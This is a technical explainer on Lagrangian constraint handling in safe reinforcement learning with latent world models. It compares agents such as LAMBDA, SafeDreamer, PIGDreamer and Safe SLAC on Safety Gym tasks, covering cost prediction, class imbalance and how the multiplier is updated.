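# Lagrangian constraint handling in latent world-model agents

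## The constrained problem and the three uses of a world model

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which marks the steps on which something harmful happens. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a limit. A common way to enforce the limit is to use a Lagrange multiplier from optimisation, a weight on cost that rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. Latent world-model agents combine the multiplier with a learned model of their surroundings. The model compresses camera images or sensor readings into a short vector and predicts how that vector, the reward and the cost will change with the agent's actions.

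An agent makes most of its dangerous mistakes before it learns a safe policy. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, point out that every interaction before that point is a chance to cause harm. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, designed their agent LAMBDA to encounter unsafe events in trajectories generated by its world model rather than in real ones. If practice inside a model can replace practice in the world, the agent should need fewer real steps and commit fewer real violations. How far that holds depends on how the agent uses its model, and world-model agents do so in quite different ways.

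### The constrained problem

Suppose a small robot has to reach a marked goal on a flat floor with circular hazard zones. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. The robot earns reward for progress towards the goal. Each step inside a hazard has a cost of 1, each step outside has a cost of 0, and the cost limit is 25 per episode.

The standard formal description is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which the literature credits to Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, and the agent picks an action $a_t$ according to its policy $\pi$, a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$. In the version that As and colleagues use, the two quantities of interest are expected sums over an episode of length $T$:

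$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big],$$

and the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,$$

with $d = 25$ for the robot.

This constraint is weaker than it may sound. It allows the robot to spend an average of 2.5% of its steps in hazards, so a policy that incurs no cost in half of its episodes and a cost of 50 in the other half complies. According to As and colleagues, a cost of this kind lets one read the constraint as a bound on the probability of visiting harmful states. That is right for the share of time the robot spends in hazards, but a limit of 25 gives no useful bound on the chance that it enters a hazard at least once, because a probability never exceeds 1. The constraint also applies only to the policy the agent is looking for, not to those it tries during training, so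 safety during training needs separate measurement.

### What the multiplier does

The Lagrangian method folds the constraint into the objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big[J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)\Big].$$

This is the same problem, as the inner minimum shows. If a policy respects the limit, $J_c(\pi)-d$ is zero or negative, so a positive $\lambda$ cannot lower the bracket, and the minimum is the full reward $J(\pi)$, reached at $\lambda=0$. If a policy breaks the limit, raising $\lambda$ lowers the bracket without bound, so the minimum is minus infinity. The outer maximisation therefore never picks a policy that breaks the limit, as long as some policy respects it.

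No algorithm sends $\lambda$ to infinity in practice. The agent alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and nudging $\lambda$ in the direction of the violation, for instance by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. A robot that averages 60 hazard steps per episode is 35 over, and $\lambda$ climbs. At an average of 10, $\lambda$ sinks towards zero. The multiplier works as an exchange rate between the two signals: at $\lambda=0.2$, a shortcut with five steps inside a hazard pays only if it gains more than one unit of reward. A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, but would then have to guess the right rate beforehand, and Hogewind and colleagues give the difficulty of that balance as a reason to keep the signals apart.

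Whenever the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and the penalty for risk shrinks. If caution reduces reward, a Lagrangian agent's cost therefore tends to settle near the limit of 25, not near zero.

### The actor and the two critics

The agent learns using three networks. The actor is the policy, which takes in the state and outputs a distribution over actions. The reward critic estimates how much reward will follow from a state under the current policy, and the cost critic does the same for cost.

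The agent uses a cost critic because cost arrives late. A robot rolling towards a hazard incurs no cost until it crosses the edge, and by then a different action may no longer help. The critic assigns the coming cost to the earlier state. Its training target for the value at step $t$ is the cost just incurred plus its own discounted estimate for the next state, $c_t+\gamma V_c(s_{t+1})$, so information about a hazard spreads backwards one step at a time. Some agents, such as LAMBDA, learn the value of a state, while Safe SLAC, by Hogewind and colleagues, learns the value of a state and an action together.

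The discount factor $\gamma$ changes the scale of the cost. LAMBDA and Safe SLAC both use 0.995 for cost. With that value, a robot that steadily spends 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode in hazards has a discounted cost of about 5 at the start of the episode, compared with a plain count of 25. Setting a limit on one of these quantities and checking it against the other therefore changes how much cost the limit allows.

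### Why one image is not enough

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the state. The robot in LAMBDA's experiments sees only a 64×64-pixel colour image from a first-person camera, which omits much of what matters for safety. The image doesn't show hazards behind the robot, and a single frame doesn't show speed. As and colleagues note that the four-legged Doggo robot also gets no information about its own joint angles. In the task where the robot pushes a box to a goal, the box blocks the view of the goal, and LAMBDA failed to learn the task. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA learned to solve the task safely, which is good evidence that the blocked view caused the failure.

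This kind of problem is a constrained *partially observable* Markov decision process. The best action depends on the whole history of observations and actions, so in principle the agent should maintain a belief, which assigns a probability to every state consistent with that history. Exact beliefs are infeasible to compute from camera images, so agents learn a compact substitute.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, go further and argue that an agent with partial observations underestimates future cost. Their theorem states that the optimal value computed with access to the true state is never smaller than the optimal value computed without it. This is unsurprising for reward, since more information cannot lower the best achievable reward. Applying the result to cost is doubtful, because the proof takes the highest-valued action at each point, and an agent under a cost constraint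 is not looking for the action with the highest cost. For any fixed policy, the exact expected cost under a belief is the average over the states that the belief allows. Missing information can distort a learned estimate of cost, but the theorem does not show whether the estimate will be too high or too low.

### How a latent world model works

The usual substitute for a belief is the latent state of a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced this design in 2019 with PlaNet, an agent that planned directly from pixels. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) traces the line from PlaNet to the Dreamer agents, which train a policy on trajectories that the model generates. LAMBDA builds on the first Dreamer, and SafeDreamer (Huang, Ji et al., 2023) and PIGDreamer build on the third.

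SafeDreamer's model state has two parts, a recurrent memory $h_t$ and a latent representation $z_t$. One real time step goes as follows.

1. A recurrent network updates the memory from the previous memory, representation and action: $h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1})$.
2. From $h_t$ alone, without the new image, the model predicts what the representation should be. This is the predicted latent state, $\hat z_t$.
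3. The encoder takes in the new image $o_t$ and, together with the memory, yields the inferred latent state $z_t$.
4. Prediction heads, small networks on top of $(h_t,z_t)$, output a reconstruction of the image, the reward and the cost.

The representation is small. SafeDreamer uses 48 variables with 48 possible values each, while a 64×64 image has 12,288 colour values. Training makes the heads accurate on recorded experience and penalises the difference between the distributions of $\hat z_t$ and $z_t$. This penalty makes imagination possible, because the agent no longer needs the image once the predicted latent state is close enough to the inferred one to replace it.

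An imagined rollout is the same loop without step 3. It starts from the latent state inferred for a recorded moment. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state, and the heads predict a reward and a cost. LAMBDA, SafeDreamer and PIGDreamer repeat this for 15 steps. The robot does not move, and no real cost accrues. Because an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the critics estimate the reward and cost beyond the 15th step.

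Training does not guarantee that the latent state keeps the information the agent needs. Wang and colleagues observe that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the agent must know to act safely. For example, only one of them might include a hazard to the side of the route.

Agents can also use world models other than the RSSM. As and colleagues say that their method needs only a model with differentiable predictions. Safe SLAC uses the latent model of an earlier agent, SLAC. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) presents SPOWL, an agent whose model has no recurrent memory or image decoder. SPOWL works from vectors of sensor readings, and its latent state summarises only the current reading.

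### Three uses of the same model

An agent can use its world model only as an encoder. The model learns to predict observations, rewards and costs, but the agent never rolls it forward to generate experience. The inferred latent state replaces the raw image as input to the actor and the critics, which learn from real transitions in a replay buffer.

In background planning, the agent generates imagined rollouts between real steps and trains the actor and critics on them. LAMBDA's settings give about 12 million imagined steps for every real episode. To choose an action, the robot then needs only a single pass through the actor network. Errors in the model can still affect its actions because, as Wang and colleagues note, a policy can retain biases it picked up in imagination.

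In online planning, the agent uses the model to choose each action. At each real step, it samples many action sequences, rolls each forward in the model, scores them on predicted reward and cost, and executes the first action of the best sequence. SafeDreamer's planner samples 500 sequences of 15 actions and repeats the search six times, for a total of 45,000 imagined steps per decision.

The table groups the agents by what chooses the real action. In the last column, an augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty on the constraint violation to steady the multiplier. A PID Lagrangian sets the multiplier with a proportional-integral-derivative controller, a standard feedback rule from engineering.

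| Agent | Use of the model | Observations | Multiplier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | Background planning | 64×64 images | Augmented Lagrangian |
| Safe SLAC | Encoder only | 64×64 images | Gradient steps on the cost of real episodes |
| SafeDreamer (OSRP) | Online planning | Images or vectors | None: drops plans over the limit, ranks the rest by reward |
| SafeDreamer (OSRP-Lag) | Online planning | Images or vectors | PID Lagrangian |
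| SafeDreamer (BSRP-Lag) | Background planning | Images or vectors | Augmented Lagrangian |
| PIGDreamer | Background planning | 64×64 images, plus privileged simulator information in training | Augmented Lagrangian |
| SPOWL | Online planning, with a switch to the actor | Vectors | Augmented Lagrangian, for the actor |

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. SafeDreamer's online variants also use imagined rollouts to train their critics and an actor that maximizes only reward. SPOWL trains its actor on latent states that the model predicts from recorded actions. This is not quite training in imagination, because the actor does not choose the actions in the rollout.

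Safe SLAC does not train on imagined rollouts, which Hogewind and colleagues list as an advantage because it saves computation. Yet later papers routinely group it with agents that do. The PIGDreamer paper by Huang and colleagues names it with LAMBDA and SafeDreamer as an application of world models. The SafeDreamer paper by Huang and colleagues also calls it model-based, although the paper's comparison table lists Safe SLAC as using neither online nor background planning. The label is defensible because Safe SLAC learns a predictive model. But a good result for Safe SLAC is evidence for learning a compact state from pixels, and it doesn't show whether training on imagined rollouts reduces violations in the real environment.

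### The benchmark and the model-free baselines

Nearly all the evidence comes from two linked sets of simulated tasks. Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released Safety Gym in 2019. Jiaming Ji and colleagues released its replacement, Safety-Gymnasium, in 2023. According to Latyshev and colleagues, Safety-Gymnasium includes all the tasks from the original, which is no longer maintained.

A task name such as PointGoal1 combines a robot, a task and a difficulty level. Point moves in a plane, with one actuator for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently powered wheels that it must coordinate to steer. Doggo must first learn to walk. In Goal, the robot drives to a target, which moves to a new random place each time the robot arrives. In Push, it must move a box to the target. In Button, it must press whichever of several buttons is lit while obstacles called "gremlins" move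 across the floor. Level 2 has more obstacles than level 1. Six of these tasks (PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1, CarGoal1 and DoggoGoal1) form the SG6 suite, which usually has a cost limit of 25. SafeDreamer's experiments use a limit of 2 and both forward and rear camera views, so its robot sees more of its surroundings than LAMBDA's does.

A low cost alone proves little here, because the robot starts each episode in a safe area and, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, could meet any limit by standing still. Some agents do roughly that. In the DoggoGoal1 runs of Latyshev and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of 2 finished with zero cost and zero reward.

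PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian are the model-free baselines for world-model agents. Both start from a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small, controlled steps. TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) limits how far each update may move the policy, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) gets a similar effect with less computation by clipping the objective. The Lagrangian versions add a cost critic and a multiplier that adapts during training. Papers use the name PPO-Lagrangian for different ways of adapting the multiplier. The SafeDreamer experiments use ordinary gradient steps, while Latyshev and colleagues describe the method as PPO with a PID Lagrangian. PPO and TRPO are on-policy, meaning that each update uses fresh experience from the current policy and then discards it, so they need many real steps. The baseline scores that As and colleagues plot come from 10 million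 steps per task (100 million for DoggoGoal1), compared with 1 or 2 million for LAMBDA.

The baselines also have an advantage in that comparison because they receive sensor vectors, including a simulated lidar that detects objects through other objects, while LAMBDA uses camera images. In PointPush1, the baselines could detect the goal even when the box blocked LAMBDA's view of it.

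## Teaching the world model to predict cost

The environment doesn't return a cost during an imagined rollout, so the world model predicts one with a cost head. The critics, the actor and any planner use this prediction in place of the real cost. If the head predicts zero cost for a hazard, the agent isn't penalized for crossing it in imagination, and it will learn to cross it in the real environment too.

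### The loss, term by term

SafeDreamer trains its world model on recorded sequences of $T=16$ steps. Huang and colleagues minimise the loss

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\alpha_q\,\mathrm{KL}\big[z_t\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(\hat z_t)\big]+\alpha_p\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{sg}(z_t)\,\|\,\hat z_t\big]-\beta_o\ln O(o_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\beta_r\ln R(r_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\beta_c\ln C(c_t\mid h_t,z_t)\Big].$$

As before, $z_t$ is the representation inferred from the memory $h_t$ and the image, and $\hat z_t$ is the one predicted from $h_t$ alone. $O$, $R$ and $C$ are the likelihoods the heads assign to the recorded image, reward and cost. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The operator sg (stop-gradient) holds its argument fixed, so each divergence adjusts only one of the two distributions.

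The divergence with weight $\alpha_p=0.5$ moves $\hat z_t$ towards $z_t$. This teaches the model, for instance, that driving forward brings a hazard closer. Safety depends on this term because the cost head is trained on inferred representations but applied to predicted ones in imagination. If the two differ too much, a head that is accurate on recorded data can be wrong for a whole rollout.

The divergence with weight $\alpha_q=0.1$ trains the encoder to move $z_t$ towards $\hat z_t$, which makes the representations easier to predict. But the encoder can also lower this divergence by dropping information that is hard to predict, including dangers such as a gremlin crossing the floor. The smaller weight limits this effect.

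The remaining terms penalise the heads for giving a low probability to the image, reward or cost that the agent recorded. All three have a weight of 1.0, but an image contains thousands of colour values and the cost is a single number. The cost term can teach the model whether the robot is inside a hazard now. The image also shows hazards that the robot hasn't reached, and the model needs that information to predict cost several steps ahead.

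### When almost every step is safe

In Safety Gym, a step is either unsafe or it isn't. As and colleagues use that prior knowledge and make LAMBDA's cost head a binary classifier, which outputs the probability $p_t$ that a step is unsafe. The standard loss for such a classifier is binary cross-entropy, here with a weight $w$ on unsafe steps:

$$-\,w\,c_t\ln p_t-(1-c_t)\ln(1-p_t).$$

Suppose first that $w=1$. LAMBDA's cost rate in PointGoal1 was 0.034, so about 34 of every 1,000 recorded steps were unsafe. A classifier that labels every step "safe" is right about 96.6% of the time on this data. But it predicts a cost of 0 for an average episode whose real cost is 34, so a policy that exceeds the limit of 25 appears to be well within it. The imbalance grows as the agent improves. LAMBDA's trained policy averaged a cost of 11.2 per episode, and the same classifier would be right 98.9% of the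 time on that policy's data.

A head that cannot tell states apart minimises cross-entropy by giving every state a cost probability of 0.034. Its predicted total of 34 per episode is correct on average, but the agent cannot use it because every route has the same predicted cost. The head's average loss is already low, about 0.15 per step compared with 0.69 for a head that always outputs one half, so learning to recognise hazards can reduce it only slightly further.

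As and colleagues therefore give unsafe steps a heavier weight in LAMBDA's loss. The effect is easy to work out. If a state is truly unsafe with probability $q$, the weighted loss is lowest at

$$p=\frac{wq}{wq+1-q}.$$

With $w=10$, a state with a true risk of 3.4% gets a predicted risk of 26%, and one with a true risk of about 9% gets a predicted risk of 50%. The head misses fewer hazards, but an agent that adds up its outputs as expected costs will overestimate the danger and may explore too little.

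Huang and colleagues tested several weights for unsafe steps in SafeDreamer's background-planning variant, running it for 1 million steps in PointGoal1 and 2 million in PointGoal2. The weight affected how the cost converged in both tasks. They conclude that a higher weight might reduce cost, perhaps by offsetting the imbalance, and recommend tuning it for each environment. The explanation is plausible, but the tests measured the whole agent's cost, which also depends on the actor, the critics and the multiplier.

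Latyshev and colleagues report that imbalance also slowed the learning of cost in their agent SPOWL and made its short-horizon cost predictions too low early in training. Underestimating cost is especially harmful then, because the policy is at its least safe and the agent commits most of its violations.

Accuracy can hide a classifier's failure to detect unsafe states, so a better test is recall, the share of unsafe states that it catches. A classifier that always answers "safe" has a recall of zero. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of "unsafe" answers that are correct. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is unusual in reporting such measures. In a maze task with an Ant robot, its cost model identified only 20–30% of hazardous states after a warm start of 30,000 steps, and needed about 500,000 steps to reach a competent F1 score.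 That score is limited because the test data came from a random policy, which may not visit the places that a trained policy reaches.

A cost head can also use the proposed actions. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. Its cost head takes the current latent state and a chunk of eight proposed actions, and predicts the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The agent averages reward over all imagined steps but computes cost from the steps with the highest predicted risk, so that a brief collision isn't averaged out over a long safe movement.

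### What reconstruction contributes

Reweighting helps only if the latent state represents the hazard. Huang and colleagues tested this by removing the image-reconstruction term from SafeDreamer's loss in PointGoal1. The agent took longer to learn to earn reward, and its cost did not fall. In PointGoal2, which has more obstacles, cost fell further when they made the latent representation $z_t$ larger. They infer that a model that reconstructs its observations more precisely also predicts cost more accurately.

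The inference is consistent with the imbalance problem. Without reconstruction, the encoder learns which parts of the image matter only from reward and cost, and cost is zero on almost every step. With reconstruction, every image that contains a hazard pushes the encoder to represent that hazard, whether or not the robot ever enters it. But removing the reconstruction term also damaged reward learning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect on the cost head.

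A decoder also lets people inspect what the model predicts. Given 25 past frames and a list of actions, SafeDreamer's model generated the next 45 steps without further images. In one PointPush2 example, the predicted frames included crates that the camera had not yet shown. The past frames don't reveal where unseen crates are, so such predictions show one plausible arrangement. A handful of examples is too few to measure how often the model predicts hazards in the right place.

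Some successful agents have no decoder. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) describes the model learned by TD-MPC2, a planning agent by Hansen and colleagues, as an implicit world model. The argument for omitting the decoder is that reconstructing observations takes a lot of computation, and much of an observation is irrelevant to control. The model instead learns to match its predicted latent state to the one the encoder computes from the next observation, and to predict reward and value. SPOWL builds on this design and also predicts cost. When Latyshev and colleagues gave SPOWL an auxiliary decoder with loss weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, safety did not improve and reward fell considerably.

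That result appears to contradict SafeDreamer's, but the two agents differ in their observations and training signals. SPOWL's lidar readings already give the direction and distance of nearby objects, so its encoder does not have to find hazards in pixels. SPOWL's world-model loss also includes the estimated future cost, which is above zero as the agent approaches a hazard, not just when it is inside one. SafeDreamer's includes only the cost of the current step. SafeDreamer therefore relies more on reconstruction to represent hazards. A decoder-free agent trained on images would be a more direct test, but Latyshev and colleagues leave image inputs to future work.

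In SafeDreamer's own sensor-vector tasks, the decoder is even more important because the agent reconstructs the sensor readings and calculates the cost from them, instead of using the cost head directly. Huang and colleagues could set the cost limit to zero in these tasks. Calculating cost from reconstructions works only where a designer knows how to compute it from an observation, which is much harder with camera images.

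### What the camera does not show

No loss can recover information that never reached the agent. The clearest case is PointPush1, where LAMBDA failed when the box hid the goal but not when the goal was visible. As and colleagues found that a version of LAMBDA that ignored cost also failed with the solid box, so excessive caution was not the reason. LAMBDA finished with a reward of 0.3, compared with 18.8 in PointGoal1, but its cost rate of 0.017 was the lowest of its six tasks, so the cost did not reveal the failure.

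The experiment concerns a hidden goal, but a hidden hazard poses the same problem for the cost head. Memory helps if the robot saw the hazard earlier. Otherwise the head can at best predict the average risk of places that look alike.

Adding cameras is a simple way to give planning agents more information, and Huang and colleagues added a rear view to SafeDreamer for this reason. They used the same settings in all their experiments, so comparisons within their paper are fair in this respect. Comparing SafeDreamer's costs with those in the original LAMBDA paper is less informative, because part of the difference may come from the extra camera.

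### PIGDreamer: extra information during training

A simulator stores the position of every object, so a simulated robot can have access to far more than its camera shows. PIGDreamer (Huang et al., ICML 2025) uses this *privileged information* to train an agent that later acts from images alone. For a quadrotor task, the information includes the relative positions of the hazards and the goal, the robot's velocity, acceleration and orientation, and its last three actions.

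The agent learns two world models side by side, a "naive" one that uses camera images and another that uses privileged information. Training has three parts.

1. **Representation alignment.** An additional network, the oracle, computes a latent state from the image and the privileged information together. The decoder reconstructs both inputs from this oracle state. A pair of divergences, of the same form as in SafeDreamer's loss, then pulls the image-only state and the oracle state together. The image encoder thereby learns to infer as much of the hidden information as the images allow.
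2. **Imagination through both models.** The actor chooses an action from the image-based latent state. Both models then predict their next states from that same action, and the cost and reward predictors use privileged as well as image-based information. Huang and colleagues call this *twisted imagination*.
3. **Asymmetric critics.** The reward and cost critics receive the latent states of both models, while the actor receives only the image-based one. The critics can therefore tell apart two situations that look identical to the camera.

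After training, the agent discards the privileged model and the critics. The deployed robot needs only its camera, the naive model and the actor.

Huang and colleagues compared PIGDreamer with SafeDreamer, LAMBDA and Safe SLAC on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using three runs per task and 4 million environment steps. They also added Lagrangian constraints to three other methods that use privileged information. Distill-Dreamer transfers knowledge from a privileged teacher to a student. Informed-Dreamer learns to reconstruct the privileged information from its observations. Scaffolder gives the privileged information to its predictors and critics, and to an extra actor used for exploration. The table shows the results on three tasks from Guard, a second safety benchmark. Each cell gives reward, then cost.

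| Agent | Ant, 8 hazards | Ant, 8 ghosts | Humanoid, 8 hazards | Average | Training time relative to SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | 2.54 / 1.00 | 10.67 / 0.93 | 0.34 / 10.80 | 4.52 / 4.24 | 1.00 |
| Distill-Dreamer | 1.32 / 10.52 | 0.50 / 1.02 | 1.41 / 24.07 | 1.08 / 11.87 | 1.43 |
| Informed-Dreamer | 1.32 / 0.03 | 10.09 / 2.54 | −1.60 / 10.72 | 3.27 / 4.43 | 1.10 |
| Scaffolder | 1.86 / 0.04 | 6.15 / 0.83 | 2.13 / 13.14 | 3.38 / 4.67 | 1.69 |
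| PIGDreamer | 14.18 / 0.92 | 15.76 / 2.28 | 2.09 / 10.56 | 10.68 / 4.59 | 1.28 |

PIGDreamer's average reward is 136% higher than SafeDreamer's, but its average cost is also slightly higher. Privileged information therefore produced a more capable agent on Guard at about the same level of safety. Most of the average gain comes from the Ant task with hazards, where SafeDreamer barely made progress.

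Huang and colleagues report that PIGDreamer earns higher reward than SafeDreamer on Safety-Gymnasium, with nearly zero cost. The size of the safety gain is hard to establish because the paper gives different costs for the same agent and task in different comparisons. PIGDreamer's cost in RacecarGoal1 is 0.83, 1.17 or 6.8, and its cost in PointButton1 is 2.01 or 12.5. The cost limit was 2, so whether the agent met it depends on the comparison.

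In a comparison with model-free methods, PIGDreamer averaged a reward of 14.5 and a cost of 6.0 over four tasks, against 9.9 and 24.9 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 5.2 and 26.6 for PPO-Lagrangian. The model-free agents, though, had a looser cost limit of 25. TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost was just under its limit, while PIGDreamer's was three times its own. The comparison doesn't show how much of PIGDreamer's lower absolute cost comes from its stricter limit.

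In the ablations, PIGDreamer without representation alignment did only marginally better than a version with no privileged information. Better critics alone therefore contributed little, and most of the benefit came from training the image encoder to extract useful features. PIGDreamer did not outperform SafeDreamer in PointButton1, which has moving gremlins. Even an agent that kept its privileged information while acting did no better there, so SafeDreamer was probably not limited by the missing information.

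Training the second model takes 28% more time than SafeDreamer on Guard and 22% more on Safety-Gymnasium. The need for privileged information is a greater restriction, because someone has to choose suitable information for each task and provide it through a simulator or extra sensors. An agent that learns in the real world from a single camera cannot use the method. Violations during training in a simulator harm nobody, so what matters there is how the finished policy behaves. PIGDreamer's experiments measure the reward and cost of trained policies, so they offer no direct evidence of fewer violations during learning.

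### How a bad cost model shows

A cost head can overestimate or underestimate cost. Overestimates are easy to notice because the agent becomes too cautious. Huang and colleagues set SafeDreamer's limit in vision tasks to 2 rather than 0 because the learned models can predict a very small cost even in a completely safe state. An error of 0.002 per step adds up to a cost of 2 over 1,000 steps. With a limit of zero, the planner might reject every plan.

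Missed hazards are harder to detect from the agent's own predictions. The actor can reduce predicted cost either by avoiding hazards or by moving into states that the cost head wrongly predicts to be safe. If predicted cost drops from 40 to 5 per episode while the robot still spends 40 steps in hazards, the policy has learned to exploit the head's mistakes. An agent that updates its multiplier from imagined cost, as LAMBDA does, will then reduce the penalty when it should increase it.

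Comparing predicted and real cost on fresh episodes exposes the problem, and two tests help locate it. The first applies the head to latent states inferred from the new images. If the head misses hazards there, the fault lies in the encoder or the classifier. The second starts from the same episodes, has the model predict 15 steps ahead using the recorded actions, and applies the head to the predicted states. If the head passes the first test but fails the second, the model is predicting the robot's future position poorly.

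## Using the latent state without imagined rollouts: Safe SLAC

Safe SLAC avoids errors in predicted latent states because its actor and critics learn only from inferred ones. Hogewind and colleagues built it by adding a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier to SLAC (stochastic latent actor-critic), an earlier agent that learns from images without a cost constraint.

### Why a good latent state might be enough

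Lee, Nagabandi and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic*, argue that an agent trained on images must learn both what the images show and what to do. Reward does little to help it interpret the images, especially early on, when the agent receives almost none. Predicting the next image gives the encoder a training signal at every step. Once the latent state is good, the agent can apply an ordinary actor-critic method to it without simulated experience.

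SLAC's results support this. On four simulated control tasks, SLAC learned from images and almost always earned as much reward as the method it builds on, soft actor-critic (SAC), which was given the true state. On four harder tasks it clearly outperformed the planning agent PlaNet. When Lee and colleagues gave a planner the real simulator in place of a learned model, it still did poorly, so prediction errors can't have been the main obstacle. They blame the planner's short horizon. That is an argument against planning a fixed number of steps ahead, but a weaker one against agents such as LAMBDA, whose critics estimate what happens after the last imagined step. The tasks also had no cost signal.

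An agent that never rolls its model forward can also work with a weaker model, because each new image corrects earlier errors in the latent state.

### From warm-up to policy

Safe SLAC learns as follows.

1. The robot takes 60,000 warm-up steps in the real environment with random actions. The agent stores the images, actions, rewards and costs in a replay buffer.
2. The agent trains its latent model on this data for 30,000 updates. As in other world models, the loss covers the image, the reward, the cost and the gap between predicted and inferred latent states.
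3. From then on, the agent alternates between collecting data with its current actor and updating the model, the critics and the actor from the buffer.

The cost critic and the multiplier can't influence actions during the warm-up because the actor isn't choosing them yet. The 60,000 steps are 60 episodes, or 6% of a 1-million-step run. If a randomly moving robot spent 5% of its time in hazards, it would incur a cost of 3,000 before learning began, twice what a policy exactly at the limit of 25 per episode would incur in the same number of steps. LAMBDA can also start from random actions.

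Skipping the warm-up would probably hurt performance. When Lee and colleagues gave SLAC's model little or no pretraining, the agent learned more slowly and sometimes ended with less reward. Doubling pretraining from 50,000 to 100,000 updates made almost no difference. Because they varied the number of updates rather than the number of random steps, it remains unclear how few random steps would be enough. A warm-up that avoided every hazard would be harmless, but it would give the model no unsafe steps to learn from.

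For each later update, the agent draws recorded sequences of length 10 from the buffer, and the encoder infers a latent state $z_t$ for each step. The cost critic $Q_c(z_t,a_t)$ estimates the discounted cost that follows an action. Its training target is

$$c_t+\gamma_c\,\bar Q_c(z_{t+1},a_{t+1}),\qquad a_{t+1}\sim\pi(\cdot\mid z_{t+1}),$$

where $\bar Q_c$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for cost. The cost $c_t$ is the recorded one, and the encoder infers both latent states from recorded images. Only the next action is new, because the agent draws it from the current actor. This is what lets the agent learn about its present policy from old data. It is also a source of error, since the robot may never have tried that action in that situation.

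The actor minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\ln\pi(a_t\mid z_t)-Q_r(z_t,a_t)+\lambda\,Q_c(z_t,a_t)\big].$$

The term with weight $\alpha$ rewards entropy, which keeps the actor trying different actions. The other two terms trade expected reward against expected cost at the rate $\lambda$. The cost limit doesn't appear in this loss, so it can affect the actor only through $\lambda$. *SGPC* (2026), a later attempt to stabilise off-policy safe learning, starts from the same trade-off between the two critics.

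Safe SLAC gives its actor the latent state instead of the history of images and actions used in SLAC, and this change may matter for safety. A latent state is a sample from a distribution, so when the robot can't tell whether a hazard lies behind a box, one sample may contain the hazard and another may not. An actor that receives a single sample gets no information about this uncertainty. Lee and colleagues warn that such an actor may be overconfident in uncertain environments, although the choice of input made little difference to reward in their own tests. Those tests didn't measure cost, where overconfidence would do the most damage.

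### Why the critic doesn't set the multiplier

Adjusting $\lambda$ requires an estimate of how much cost the policy incurs. The cost critic is a convenient source because it can estimate this from any batch of old data. The off-policy Lagrangian method in *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a collection of safe-learning methods for autonomous driving, compares the critic's value with the limit. Hogewind and colleagues found that when the critic also set the multiplier, bias in its estimates prevented Safe SLAC from learning safe policies. They therefore adjust $\lambda$ using the real, undiscounted cost of training episodes.

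*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests how such a bias arises. Suppose three actions all have a true cost value of 4, and the critic estimates 3, 4 and 5. The estimates are correct on average, but an actor that minimises estimated cost picks the action with the estimate of 3. That estimate then enters the training target for the previous state, so the error spreads to earlier states. Old data worsens the underestimation because it covers the current policy's actions poorly. In the paper's experiments, a Lagrangian version of SAC severely underestimated cost and often violated its constraint.

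If the same critic also sets the multiplier $\lambda$, nothing corrects its error, and $\lambda$ can drop while the robot is still over the cost limit. If real episode costs set $\lambda$ instead, it keeps rising until the robot spends less time in hazards.

This makes some critic errors harmless. If the critic's estimates are half the true cost everywhere, $\lambda$ can settle at twice its usual value, which leaves the actor's trade-off unchanged. A constant error also has no effect, because it is the same for all actions. But no value of $\lambda$ can make up for a critic that misses one type of hazard. If the critic assigns zero cost to the moving gremlins in PointButton1, a higher $\lambda$ makes the robot stay farther from fixed obstacles, but it still drives into gremlins. The multiplier also rises only after the robot has exceeded the limit in the real environment.

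Miranda and Bernardino, in *Distributional Safety Critic for Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic*, had the same problem with DS-SLAC, a variant whose cost critic learns the whole distribution of future cost instead of the average. When they updated the multiplier from the replay buffer, learning became highly unstable and often ended in an unsafe policy. The only remedy they found was to update it from real episode costs. Two groups have therefore reported this problem, though their agents share most of their design.

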